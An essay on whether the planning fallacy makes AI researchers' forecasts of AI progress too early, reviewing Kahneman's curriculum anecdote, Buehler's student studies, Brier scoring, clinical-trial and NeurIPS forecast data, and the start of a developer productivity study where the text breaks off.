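# The planning fallacy and AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress

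## The planning fallacy, the inside view and the question about AI researchers

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the late 1970s, and later researchers found it in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. AI researchers make a related kind of prediction when they estimate the year by which AI systems will have some ability. It is hard to tell whether the same bias makes these estimates too early, because a forecast about the whole of AI is only partly a forecast about the forecaster's own work.

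### A textbook that took eight years

The best-known case of the planning fallacy comes from Kahneman's own life. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman says he put together a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in developing curricula. The team met every Friday for about a year. It produced a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, tried out a few lessons, and felt that things were going well. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

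Kahneman then asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how they had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox could think of quite a few, and said about 40% of them had never finished. He couldn't recall any of the others taking less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox said it was a little below average, though minutes earlier he had written down about two years, like everybody else.

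The team discussed it briefly and carried on. It finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had long since left and the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

This story warrants some caution because Kahneman told it many times and the details vary a little. The 1993 version, quoted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives a 40% failure rate and then, a few lines later, an even chance of failure. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, admitted that he no longer knew whether he remembered the event or the story. He also thought it was a fluke that Fox's figures fitted the outcome so well, and did not want anyone to count it as evidence. The evidence for the planning fallacy comes from experiments, such as one in which students expected on average to hand in their theses in 34 days but took 56.

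The story does clearly show a person who had the right information and didn't use it. When a listener in 2007 suggested that Fox had given the two-year estimate merely to be tactful, Kahneman disagreed. Fox knew enough to see that his estimate was absurd, but he had not connected it with what he knew about other teams until somebody asked about them.

### Information about the case and information about its class

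People still use Kahneman and Tversky's names for the two ways of answering Kahneman's question. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, such as its plan, parts and obstacles. The team extrapolated from the number of chapters it meant to write and the time the first two had taken, perhaps adding a few months for safety. But the later chapters were harder, and nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed them.

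An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Those cases are the reference class (here, teams writing a new curriculum), and the base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome, such as the 40% of teams that gave up. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that people have since come to use "outside view" more broadly. Only the narrow sense matters for the planning fallacy.

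The concept of the planning fallacy rests on a distinction between singular and distributional information, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew in *Intuitive Prediction*, the technical report behind their 1979 paper. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, while distributional information is knowledge of how outcomes vary across similar cases. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the singular information is its author, style and plot, and the distributional information is the sales figures of novels generally. People rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. The report's examples include scientists, who are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many schedules.

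Kahneman and Tversky use a building project to explain why this makes people's forecasts too early, rather than wrong in no particular direction. The building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. Suppose that ten things must go right, each independently with a probability of 95%. The chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A planner who looks at the items one by one sees no reason to expect a delay, though the chance of one is about 40%. Adding extra time for delays seldom corrects the error, because the new estimate stays too close to the original.

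Two other remarks in the same report bear on AI. Kahneman and Tversky say that close acquaintance with a case, or intense involvement in it, can hide the relevance of the distribution. If so, closeness to the work (how directly a forecaster takes part in building the technology) ought to make forecasts worse. But they also say that some prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information available. Their example is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. The date by which AI will match human experts looks much more like the leukemia case than like the textbook, and there may be no one who, like Seymour Fox, knows how comparable projects went. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, make a similar point about ordinary projects. They say forecasting from a reference class works best where a forecaster can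 readily identify comparable projects, and they think such situations are relatively rare. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula for combining distributional information with information about the particular case, but it also requires a reference class.

Optimism bias, which is easily confused with the planning fallacy, is the wider tendency to overrate the chance of good outcomes for oneself or one's project. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, a study of financial expectations, gives the examples of people overestimating their future earnings and underestimating their risk of divorce. The planning fallacy is narrower and odder. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) point out in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* that it combines a rather pessimistic general belief with an optimistic specific one. For example, an academic takes a full briefcase home on Friday and expects to finish all the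 work in it, despite knowing that they never got past the first job or two on any previous weekend.

### Early, late and calibrated forecasts

"Optimistic" is ambiguous when applied to AI dates, since many of the people who expect powerful AI soon are afraid of it. "Early" and "late" are clearer. A forecast is early if its date falls before the event and late if its date falls after it. The thesis students made early forecasts. An engineer who in 2020 expected AI to gain some ability in 2040, and saw it do so in 2025, made a late one.

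An own-project forecast is a prediction about the forecaster's own work, such as "My group will have this system working by June." A field forecast is a prediction about what a whole field will achieve, such as "Some AI system will be able to do this by 2028." The planning fallacy by definition concerns own-project forecasts, specifically forecasts of when a task will be finished. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the finishing date from the hours of work the task will take, which people judge with less bias, because interruptions and competing duties delay the finishing date without adding to the work.

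A forecaster's confidence can be checked separately from the direction of their errors. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities they give, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. One test asks people for a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown number. The truth should fall outside the range in 2% of cases, but in the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically did so in more than 25%. Their respondents did worse when they knew less, missing 28% of the time on the distance from New Delhi to Peking and 15% on the almost equal distance from London to Tel Aviv, which they knew more about. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature, by contrast, were calibrated almost exactly. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback, neither of which is available to someone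 forecasting a one-time AI milestone ten years away.

The usual measure of accuracy for such probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. With *f* for the forecast and *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*f* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and perfect foresight scores 0. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original 1950 version adds up the error over every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions.) Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives a score of 0.086 on one set of questions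 for superforecasters, generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments.

Suppose that four AI milestones might each be reached by the end of next year, and that two of them are. An enthusiast gave all four a probability of 90%. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01 for each milestone that was reached and 0.81 for each that was not, so the average is 0.41. Answering 50% throughout would have scored 0.25, which is much better. A doubter who gave all four 10% also scores 0.41, because the same squared gaps occur with the milestones swapped. A better-informed forecaster, who gave 80% to the two that happened and 30% to the two that did not, scores 0.065.

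The Brier score therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster tends to predict events too early or too late. Comparing the average stated probability with the share of events that happened does show this. The enthusiast's average was 90% and the doubter's was 10%, while 50% of the events happened. Judging bias from predicted dates can also mislead if the event hasn't happened yet, because every predicted date that has passed was too early and no prediction can yet have proved too late. A list of failed predictions of human-level AI, compiled before human-level AI exists, will therefore contain only early ones, whatever the forecasters' real bias.

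### Are researchers' dates too early?

Researchers who are too optimistic about their own projects might also predict AI milestones too early. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, raised this possibility when it asked why researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. Its *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests that the planning fallacy about building AGI would naturally make their forecasts earlier. It also lists two other explanations. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to know something true that others haven't learned yet, or the field may attract people who already thought AGI was near. All three would produce the same early forecasts, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that expertise is hard to rule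 out.

The argument from the planning fallacy has a weakness, because researchers could be wrong about all their own deadlines and still be right about the field. A forecast about the field comes true when anyone reaches the milestone, even if the forecaster's own project is late.

The question is pressing because the forecast dates are now so close. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disagrees, without accusing anyone of bias. The new evidence behind the forecast is a report on how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that this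 evidence concerns the automation of AI research and leaves open whether the gains will carry over to everything else.

A government official who cannot judge that dispute on its merits still has to decide how much weight to give a forecast. Suppose AI researchers predict that a development is two years away. If they err as the thesis students did, who took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, it would arrive in a little over three years. If they err as the curriculum team did, it would take eight. Safety rules that take four years to put in place would be too late in the first case and comfortably early in the second. If the researchers have no such bias, officials who assume a later date would leave themselves less time to prepare.

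Wishful thinking does not explain every short forecast, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause. Christiano may be mistaken, but he is not hoping for this outcome, so any bias in a forecast like his would have to act through beliefs about how fast the work is going.

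Forecasts of AI progress can also be too late. The heads of AI companies might be expected to forecast too early, since they need to raise money and probably wouldn't be in the business if they weren't optimistic about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts this but doesn't dismiss their forecasts, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that the company leaders' were a little early. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, and their forecasts were too late. AI experts did better than those two groups, but their forecasts were also too late. Pushing the experts' dates back to allow for the planning fallacy would have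 made their forecasts for those months less accurate.

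## How people come to underestimate the time their own work takes

Whether to move an AI researcher's forecast later to correct for the planning fallacy depends on what causes the fallacy. If it comes from the way people plan their own work, it may not affect their forecasts about other people's work. It could affect forecasts by anyone with a stake in the outcome if it comes from wanting the work to be done soon. Psychologists have tested both explanations and a third, that people remember past work as taking less time than it did.

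The usual explanation is that people estimate a finishing date by imagining the task from start to end, and they imagine it going well. If they think of past delays at all, those delays seem to have had causes that won't recur, so they don't adjust the date. Buehler and colleagues tested this explanation in five studies of university students.

### From a scenario to a date

In the first of these studies, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students in the last term of their thesis course and asked each for three dates for handing in the thesis: a best guess, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

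| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, so even the worst-case dates were a week too early, though that gap could be due to chance. The 55.5-day figure leaves out four students who still hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters later, so the true average was higher. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. People can therefore predict roughly which projects will take longer and still underestimate the time nearly all of them take.

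The thesis students' best guesses were much closer to their best-case forecasts than to the time they actually took. The guesses were six or seven days longer than the best case, so the students allowed for some trouble, but not nearly enough. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, cites a stronger result from the psychologist Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, who found that people's "best guess" and "best case" forecasts were indistinguishable.

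A thesis is unusual work, so Buehler and colleagues next asked 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within the week. School assignments took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been about 70% to 74% sure of meeting their dates, but only around 40% met them. Other students did worse when they named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. According to *Planning Fallacy*, 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

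The researchers also tested whether the students gave optimistic dates only to look efficient. They told some of the 104 students that they would compare predictions with results, which should have encouraged honest dates, but the bias was just as large. The question isn't fully settled, because Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone reported in 2006 that people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

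In the third study, 78 students, each alone, spoke every thought into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it with projects that had gone well.

These recordings show what people talk about while predicting, which may differ from what influences their predictions. For instance, the students hardly mentioned their deadlines, yet their predicted dates followed the deadlines closely. Students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, but so few mentioned it that the comparison means little.

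An experiment on Christmas shopping gives better evidence that the scenario itself leads people to predict an early date. *Planning Fallacy* reports that Buehler's group asked some people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before Christmas.

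The evidence that people explain away past delays is weaker. After making their predictions, the students in the tape-recorder study described one time they had missed their own forecast and one time a friend had missed theirs. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for their friend's. In the same way, an academic who got nothing done last weekend may blame a visit from the in-laws and expect to be productive this weekend because they have left. But as Buehler and colleagues point out, the students chose which episodes to describe and may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

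### Ten steps that each probably go well

Like Kahneman and Tversky's building project, a plan with many steps can easily run late even if each step will probably go well. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of being on time, and a delay in one makes a delay in another no more likely, the chance that all ten are on time is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

So the project will have at least one late step about two times in three.

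Every other particular story is less likely than the smooth one. For example, the chance that step six runs late and the rest go to plan is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039. The smooth story is nine times as likely as this one, and more than nine times as likely as any particular story with two or more delays. A planner who looks for the most probable scenario will therefore choose the smooth one and be wrong most of the time.

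Real delays often share a cause. If a key person falls ill or the money runs out, several steps can slip at once. In the extreme case, the ten steps are either all on time or all late, so the whole project has the same 90% chance of being on time as each step. In an intermediate case, a shared setback with a 5% chance delays every step, and separate mishaps account for the rest of each step's 10% risk. The project then has about a 55% chance of no delays.

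Correlated delays make the bad outcomes worse. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of adding a month's delay. The average total delay is one month whether or not the delays are correlated. If they are independent, the project has a little over a 1% chance of slipping by four months or more. If all the steps slip together, it has a 10% chance of slipping by ten months. A team whose delays are correlated will usually finish on time and occasionally finish very late, so its members might go years without learning that their forecasts are too early on average.

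The calculation also assumes that a step can be late but never early. If a step finishes early and the next one can start at once, the time saved offsets delays elsewhere. The offset is usually partial, because a two-week step can save at most two weeks but can overrun by months.

### Connecting the past with the present

If people underestimate how long their work will take because they ignore their own history, reminding them of it should help. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their fourth study, in which 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. The students didn't know that the computer logged when they finished.

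A control group only predicted when they would finish the tutorial. A second group first reported how far ahead of their deadlines they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep those experiences in mind when predicting. A third group reported the same history, then worked out when they would finish if they left the tutorial as late as they usually left such work, and wrote a believable story, based on their past experience, in which they finished at that time.

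| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Connected the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did not reliably change predictions. Students in the second group had just written that they normally finished about a day before the deadline, yet they predicted finishing the current task several days before. The bias disappeared only when students connected the past to the present task. This exercise may have worked simply by making them imagine a slower version of events. That explanation can't be ruled out, because no group wrote a pessimistic story without referring to the past.

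Removing the bias didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The third group missed by as many days as the others, but its errors were a mix of overestimates and underestimates. That would help a manager who adds up a hundred forecasts, because the errors would cancel out, but it would help someone relying on a single forecast much less.

The fifth study tested whether people make the same mistake about others. Another 123 students each predicted when one member of the control group would finish the tutorial. Each observer saw that person's deadline and predicted date, along with the person's thoughts about the task, record on earlier assignments, or both. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, while the people doing the work had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers therefore overestimated the time by 1.7 days and the people doing the work underestimated it by 1.3, with no statistically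 reliable difference in overall accuracy.

Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with only 2% of the doers, and observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often. Access to the record explains only part of the gap, because observers who saw only the person's plans still predicted 8.0 days. Someone judging whether a plan is credible probably looks for its weak points, while the person making the plan is working out how to carry it out.

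The observers' forecasts were too late because they relied on the doers' record, which was slower than the present case. The doers reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial much earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to err in the other direction when a task runs slower than earlier ones did. Likewise, outsiders' forecasts of AI progress will be too late if AI moves faster than the cases they compare it with, and too early if it moves more slowly.

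### Wanting to finish early

A 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald found that Canadian taxpayers mailed their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. The taxpayers knew when they had filed in earlier years, but thought this year would be different. Taxpayers who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, made more optimistic predictions than those who didn't.

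People who expect refunds may differ from other taxpayers in many ways, so an experiment that assigns the incentive is a better test. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, had run such an experiment with anagrams. After two timed rounds, participants predicted how long the third would take. Some could win money by finishing quickly, some by predicting accurately, and some by doing either. The rest were offered no money for speed or accuracy.

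The two experiments had mixed results. In the first, the prize for accuracy made the bias worse, mainly because people took longer over the anagrams, but this didn't happen again in the second. In the second, the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times but also made them faster, so their shorter predictions were partly justified. The participants' reported reasoning is more informative. Those offered money for accuracy were more likely to base their predictions on their average time in earlier rounds, while those offered money for speed were more likely to discount their earlier times and expect to improve. An incentive can therefore affect a forecast by changing which evidence seems relevant to the forecaster, without anyone intending to mislead.

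Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008), in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, reviewed the psychologists' experiments and concluded that paying people for speed worsens the bias, while paying them for accurate predictions reduces it. They also suggested that people might be too optimistic because expecting an unpleasant job to be short makes them feel better until it is done, and being slightly wrong does little harm.

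A little optimism can make the work ahead much less unpleasant while adding little to its total burden. Suppose a job needs 20 hours over two days, and the burden of a day's work grows with the square of the hours. A realist works 10 hours each day, for a total burden of 10² + 10² = 200. An optimist who thinks the job needs 18 hours works 9 on the first day and then has to work 11 on the second, for a total of 9² + 11² = 202, which is 1% higher. But on the first day, the optimist expects the second day's burden to be 81 instead of 100, which makes the prospect 19% less unpleasant. As the error gets larger, the added burden grows faster than the comfort.

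MacDonald describes a finding by the psychologist S. J. Byram that fits this theory. People first estimated how long a tedious task would take without knowing whether they would have to do it. When they later came to the laboratory to do it, they lowered their estimates. The theory also implies that people shouldn't underestimate work they don't mind doing, and Brunnermeier and colleagues say the experiments support this. The theory has more trouble explaining why students lost their bias after connecting their past to the computer tutorial, since that exercise didn't make the tutorial any less unpleasant.

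### Misremembering how long things took

All of this assumes that people have roughly the right information about the past and fail to use it. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a paper on how earlier tasks affect predictions, states explicitly that people remember how they did on similar tasks but typically ignore it. In 2005 Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories, but that the memories are wrong. Someone who remembers an hour-long job as having taken 45 minutes, and relies on that memory, will predict 45 minutes for the next one.

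The two accounts lead to different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If people underestimate because they imagine the work going smoothly, their estimates should be worst when they have no experience to correct that picture. But if they underestimate because they remember past tasks as taking less time than they did, they should not consistently underestimate a new task, because they have no memory of doing it.

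In one test of the memory account, students at the University of California, San Diego looked over instructions for folding three paper rabbits. Those who estimated the time before folding typically said 20 minutes and took 11. Those who estimated it afterwards typically said 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. The students who were new to the task overestimated, as the memory account implies.

In a larger experiment, 544 students folded one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long that had taken, and others predicted how long three more would take. With practice, both kinds of estimate shifted from too long to too short. The most practised students underestimated the most, yet their predictions missed by 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 minutes for the least practised. Experience made their predictions more biased but also more accurate, so bias alone is not enough to judge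 a forecaster.

The accounts also imply different remedies. If people neglect accurate memories, they need help applying them, but if their memories are inaccurate, they need records. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told people how long a task had really taken, and predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. In one, they approached people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long the task took others on average. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, a later paper on the memory account, describes giving people this information as one of the only methods known to both reduce the bias and improve accuracy. The exercise with the computer tutorial had reduced the bias but not improved accuracy.

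Bad memory can't fully explain these underestimates, though. The students in the tutorial experiment remembered finishing earlier assignments very close to the deadline. Forecasts based on those memories would have been much too late. The taxpayers also knew their own records, as did a group of Japanese students in *Planning Fallacy*. Those students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which they said was usual for them.

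The disagreement shrinks once predictions of finishing dates are separated from estimates of working time. The origami students estimated minutes of work, which people may well misremember. The taxpayers and essay writers predicted finishing dates, and they remembered their past ones quite well. Forecasts of AI milestones are also dates, but for things nobody has done before. No one has built a machine that matches human experts, so no one can misremember how long it took, and the memory account gives no reason to expect forecasts of that event to be too early. Researchers could still underestimate familiar parts of the work because they misremember, for example, how long the last training run took to set up.

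### Listing the parts of a task

In 2004, Kruger and Evans tested a remedy in which people list the parts of a task before estimating how long the whole will take. The idea comes from support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's account of how people judge likelihoods. When people break an event into its components, they think of possibilities they had overlooked and give more weight to those they had already considered. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Moher summarises the finding that people who break a task into steps give longer estimates and show a much smaller planning fallacy.

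A difference in the kind of detail may explain why listing a task's parts increases estimates, when more detail led to earlier forecasts in the Christmas shopping experiment. A plan of where and when to shop describes how the shopping will get done, which could make people more confident. Listing the parts shows how much there is to do, including things a person might otherwise forget, like wrapping the presents, and so could increase the estimate.

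The remedy has done poorly in other studies. Before Kruger and Evans, Byram had asked people how long it would take to assemble a computer stand. MacDonald reports that estimating each component first made no significant difference, and neither did listing possible surprises. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and found that breaking up a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy.

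Carney (2023) may have found a reason for the disagreement. Listing the parts of a task lengthened people's estimates when they saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance, as with traffic on the way to an airport, but not when they saw it as a gap in their own knowledge, as with an unfamiliar form whose length is fixed but unknown to them. Carney measured the estimates and left for later work whether they become more accurate. If the pattern holds, listing parts would do little to lengthen estimates for a research problem that is hard mainly because people don't know what the solution requires.

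### Short tasks and software projects

Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. The pattern resembles a rule Karl von Vierordt described in 1868, that people overestimate short past durations and underestimate long ones.

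*Self-regulation of time*, a 2022 paper on how students manage their work, notes that researchers still disagree about whether people generally overestimate or underestimate how long tasks take. They disagree partly because some study when people finish long, real assignments, while others time short tasks in a laboratory. The tendency to predict finishing too early is clearest for long tasks that people have to fit around the rest of their lives.

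Paid software work resembles AI research more closely than student essays do, and its overruns are smaller than its reputation suggests. *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, by Jørgensen and Faugli, cites a 2003 review that put the average cost overrun of software projects at about 30%. A programmer commenting on *Planning Fallacy* repeats the familiar advice among programmers to double your best guess. That advice is about dates, but applied to budgets it would allow for a 100% overrun, well above the average. The Sydney Opera House, which appears in many accounts of the planning fallacy, is a poor guide to ordinary projects because it cost more than fourteen times its original estimate.

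Jørgensen and Faugli also examined whether a company could get more realistic estimates by avoiding optimistic estimators, and apparently it can't. They gave 25 software engineering students a standard test of optimism and asked them to predict their exam marks. The most pessimistic student on the test made the most overoptimistic prediction, expecting an A and receiving a D. Among 14 senior project managers who estimated the work in the same software project, general optimism also barely predicted who would give a low estimate. The samples are small, but they suggest that a pessimistic temperament doesn't keep a forecaster from predicting dates that are too early.

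People's memories of past work and their earlier forecasts are somewhat better guides to how optimistic their estimates will be. In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke paid 20 professionals to complete the same five programming tasks, each estimating the effort for a task just before starting it. Across this and three other experiments, the more optimistic engineers tended to have been optimistic in earlier predictions and to be surer of their estimates. They were also less skilled, and a year later they recalled less accurately how much effort the tasks had taken. The link with poor recall fits the memory account, though low skill might cause both the underestimates and the poor recall. Much of the variation between engineers looked random, so even someone's past estimates are of limited use in predicting how optimistic the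 next one will be.

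## How well researchers forecast their own projects

Most of the people in these experiments were students or programmers. Trained scientists might do better, because they learn to reason about uncertain evidence and the senior ones have seen many projects run late. Clinical trials provide a good test, because the people who run them publicly register a closing date and a target number of patients before they begin.

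### Trials that nearly always closed late

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) wrote to the principal investigators (the scientists in charge) of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave three probabilities for one trial: that it would close by its registered date, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that its main result would be statistically significant in favour of the new treatment. The researchers later checked the outcomes. Some became known sooner than others, so the number of trials differs between the three events.

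| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score of a base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes by the registered date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Recruits the planned number | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, especially closing on time. Among trials whose investigators thought closing on time more likely than not, 86% missed the date, compared with about 87% of all the trials. An optimistic forecast therefore barely helped predict whether a trial would close on time.

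The base-rate rule in the last column gives every trial the same probability, which is the success rate in a larger group of trials. That rate was 27.3% for closing on time, 54.0% for recruitment and 48.3% for a positive result. The rule did far better than the investigators on closing dates and clearly better on recruitment. The investigators also did worse on both than they would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

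The comparison is a little unfair to the investigators, because the researchers took the rates for closing and recruitment from trials registered in the same years, whose outcomes nobody could have looked up when the forecasts were due. But the rule's 27.3% was still twice the true figure, probably because it came only from trials that had finished, while the 536 included trials still open after their closing dates. Even a very rough estimate of how often trials run late would therefore have been more accurate than the investigators' forecasts.

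If the investigators had all given their average answer of 72.2%, their score on closing dates would have been about 0.46. Their actual score was worse, at 0.52, because some were more confident than others and the more confident ones were hardly more likely to be right.

Benjamin and colleagues measured this ability to tell trials apart separately from overall optimism. In a random pair of trials, one with a positive result and one without, the investigator of the positive trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 64% for recruitment and only 55% for closing on time. The 55% might be chance, so the investigators knew next to nothing about whether they would keep to their schedules.

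The investigators answered a different question from the thesis students, who predicted how long their work would take and whose predicted and actual times were strongly correlated. The investigators had already used that kind of judgment to set the registered date, presumably choosing later dates for longer trials, and then had to say whether the date would hold. Their weaker result therefore doesn't necessarily mean they were worse at judging how long the work would take. They may have known well which trials would take longest.

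The study's main weakness is that only 16.7% of the people invited took part. The participants resembled a random sample of 100 who didn't, both in their publication records and, roughly, in the kinds of trial they ran, but they may not have been equally optimistic. They had no reward for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five, which suggests that some of them didn't think very hard. Others may have wanted to sound confident about a date they had announced in public. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13% and 72%.

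It is less clear that being in charge of a trial caused the optimism, because Benjamin and colleagues did not have outsiders forecast the same trials. They mention an earlier study of neurologists in which people working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. That study was about whether treatments would work, so people running a trial may still be more optimistic than outsiders about its closing date.

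### AI researchers and their papers

In 2021, AI researchers made comparable forecasts about papers they had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked every author for the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers, and noted in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

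Seymour Fox had to recall how other curriculum teams had done, but these authors had the base rate in front of them, and most still disregarded it. The minority who gave a probability of 35% or less were about right on average. Above 35%, the authors' confidence was unrelated to the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance did no better than those given 50%.

Experience helped only slightly, if at all. The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewing, had a Brier score of 0.33, and those invited as ordinary reviewers had 0.36, a difference that could be chance. The senior authors had probably rejected many papers themselves, but they did worse than they would have by answering 50% for every paper. Answering 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

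Chance in reviewing makes single decisions hard to predict, but it can't explain why the average forecast was more than twice the acceptance rate. When the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed about 23% of them. Even co-authors ranking the same two joint papers by scientific contribution disagreed about a third of the time. If decisions depend partly on chance, authors have a reason to give forecasts near the acceptance rate.

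The survey received answers for 26.7% of possible author-paper pairs. The papers covered had a 27% acceptance rate, about the same as the rest, so the respondents hadn't written unusually weak papers. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, despite a promise of confidentiality.

These forecasts show optimism bias rather than the planning fallacy. The authors overrated their own papers' chances of acceptance, but they weren't predicting how long anything would take, because the papers were finished and the conference had set the date of its decision. They also misjudged a competition. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions cannot give most authors a 70% chance, however good the papers are, whereas every clinical trial could in principle close on time.

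Optimism of this kind can still make forecast dates too early when a researcher has to try again after each failure. Suppose a researcher needs one success, each attempt takes six months, and the chance of success is the same every time. A researcher who believes that chance is 70% should expect to need about 1.4 attempts, or nearly nine months. If the chance is actually 25.8%, the expected number is 3.9 attempts, which take almost two years. The forecast would then be more than a year too early, even if the researcher was right about how long each attempt takes.

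### Developers working with AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of working time with the results of a randomised experiment. The researchers, from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects. The tasks averaged two hours, and the developers had worked on the projects for five years on average. For each task, a developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then flipped a virtual coin to decide whether the developer could use AI.

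| | Change in working time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
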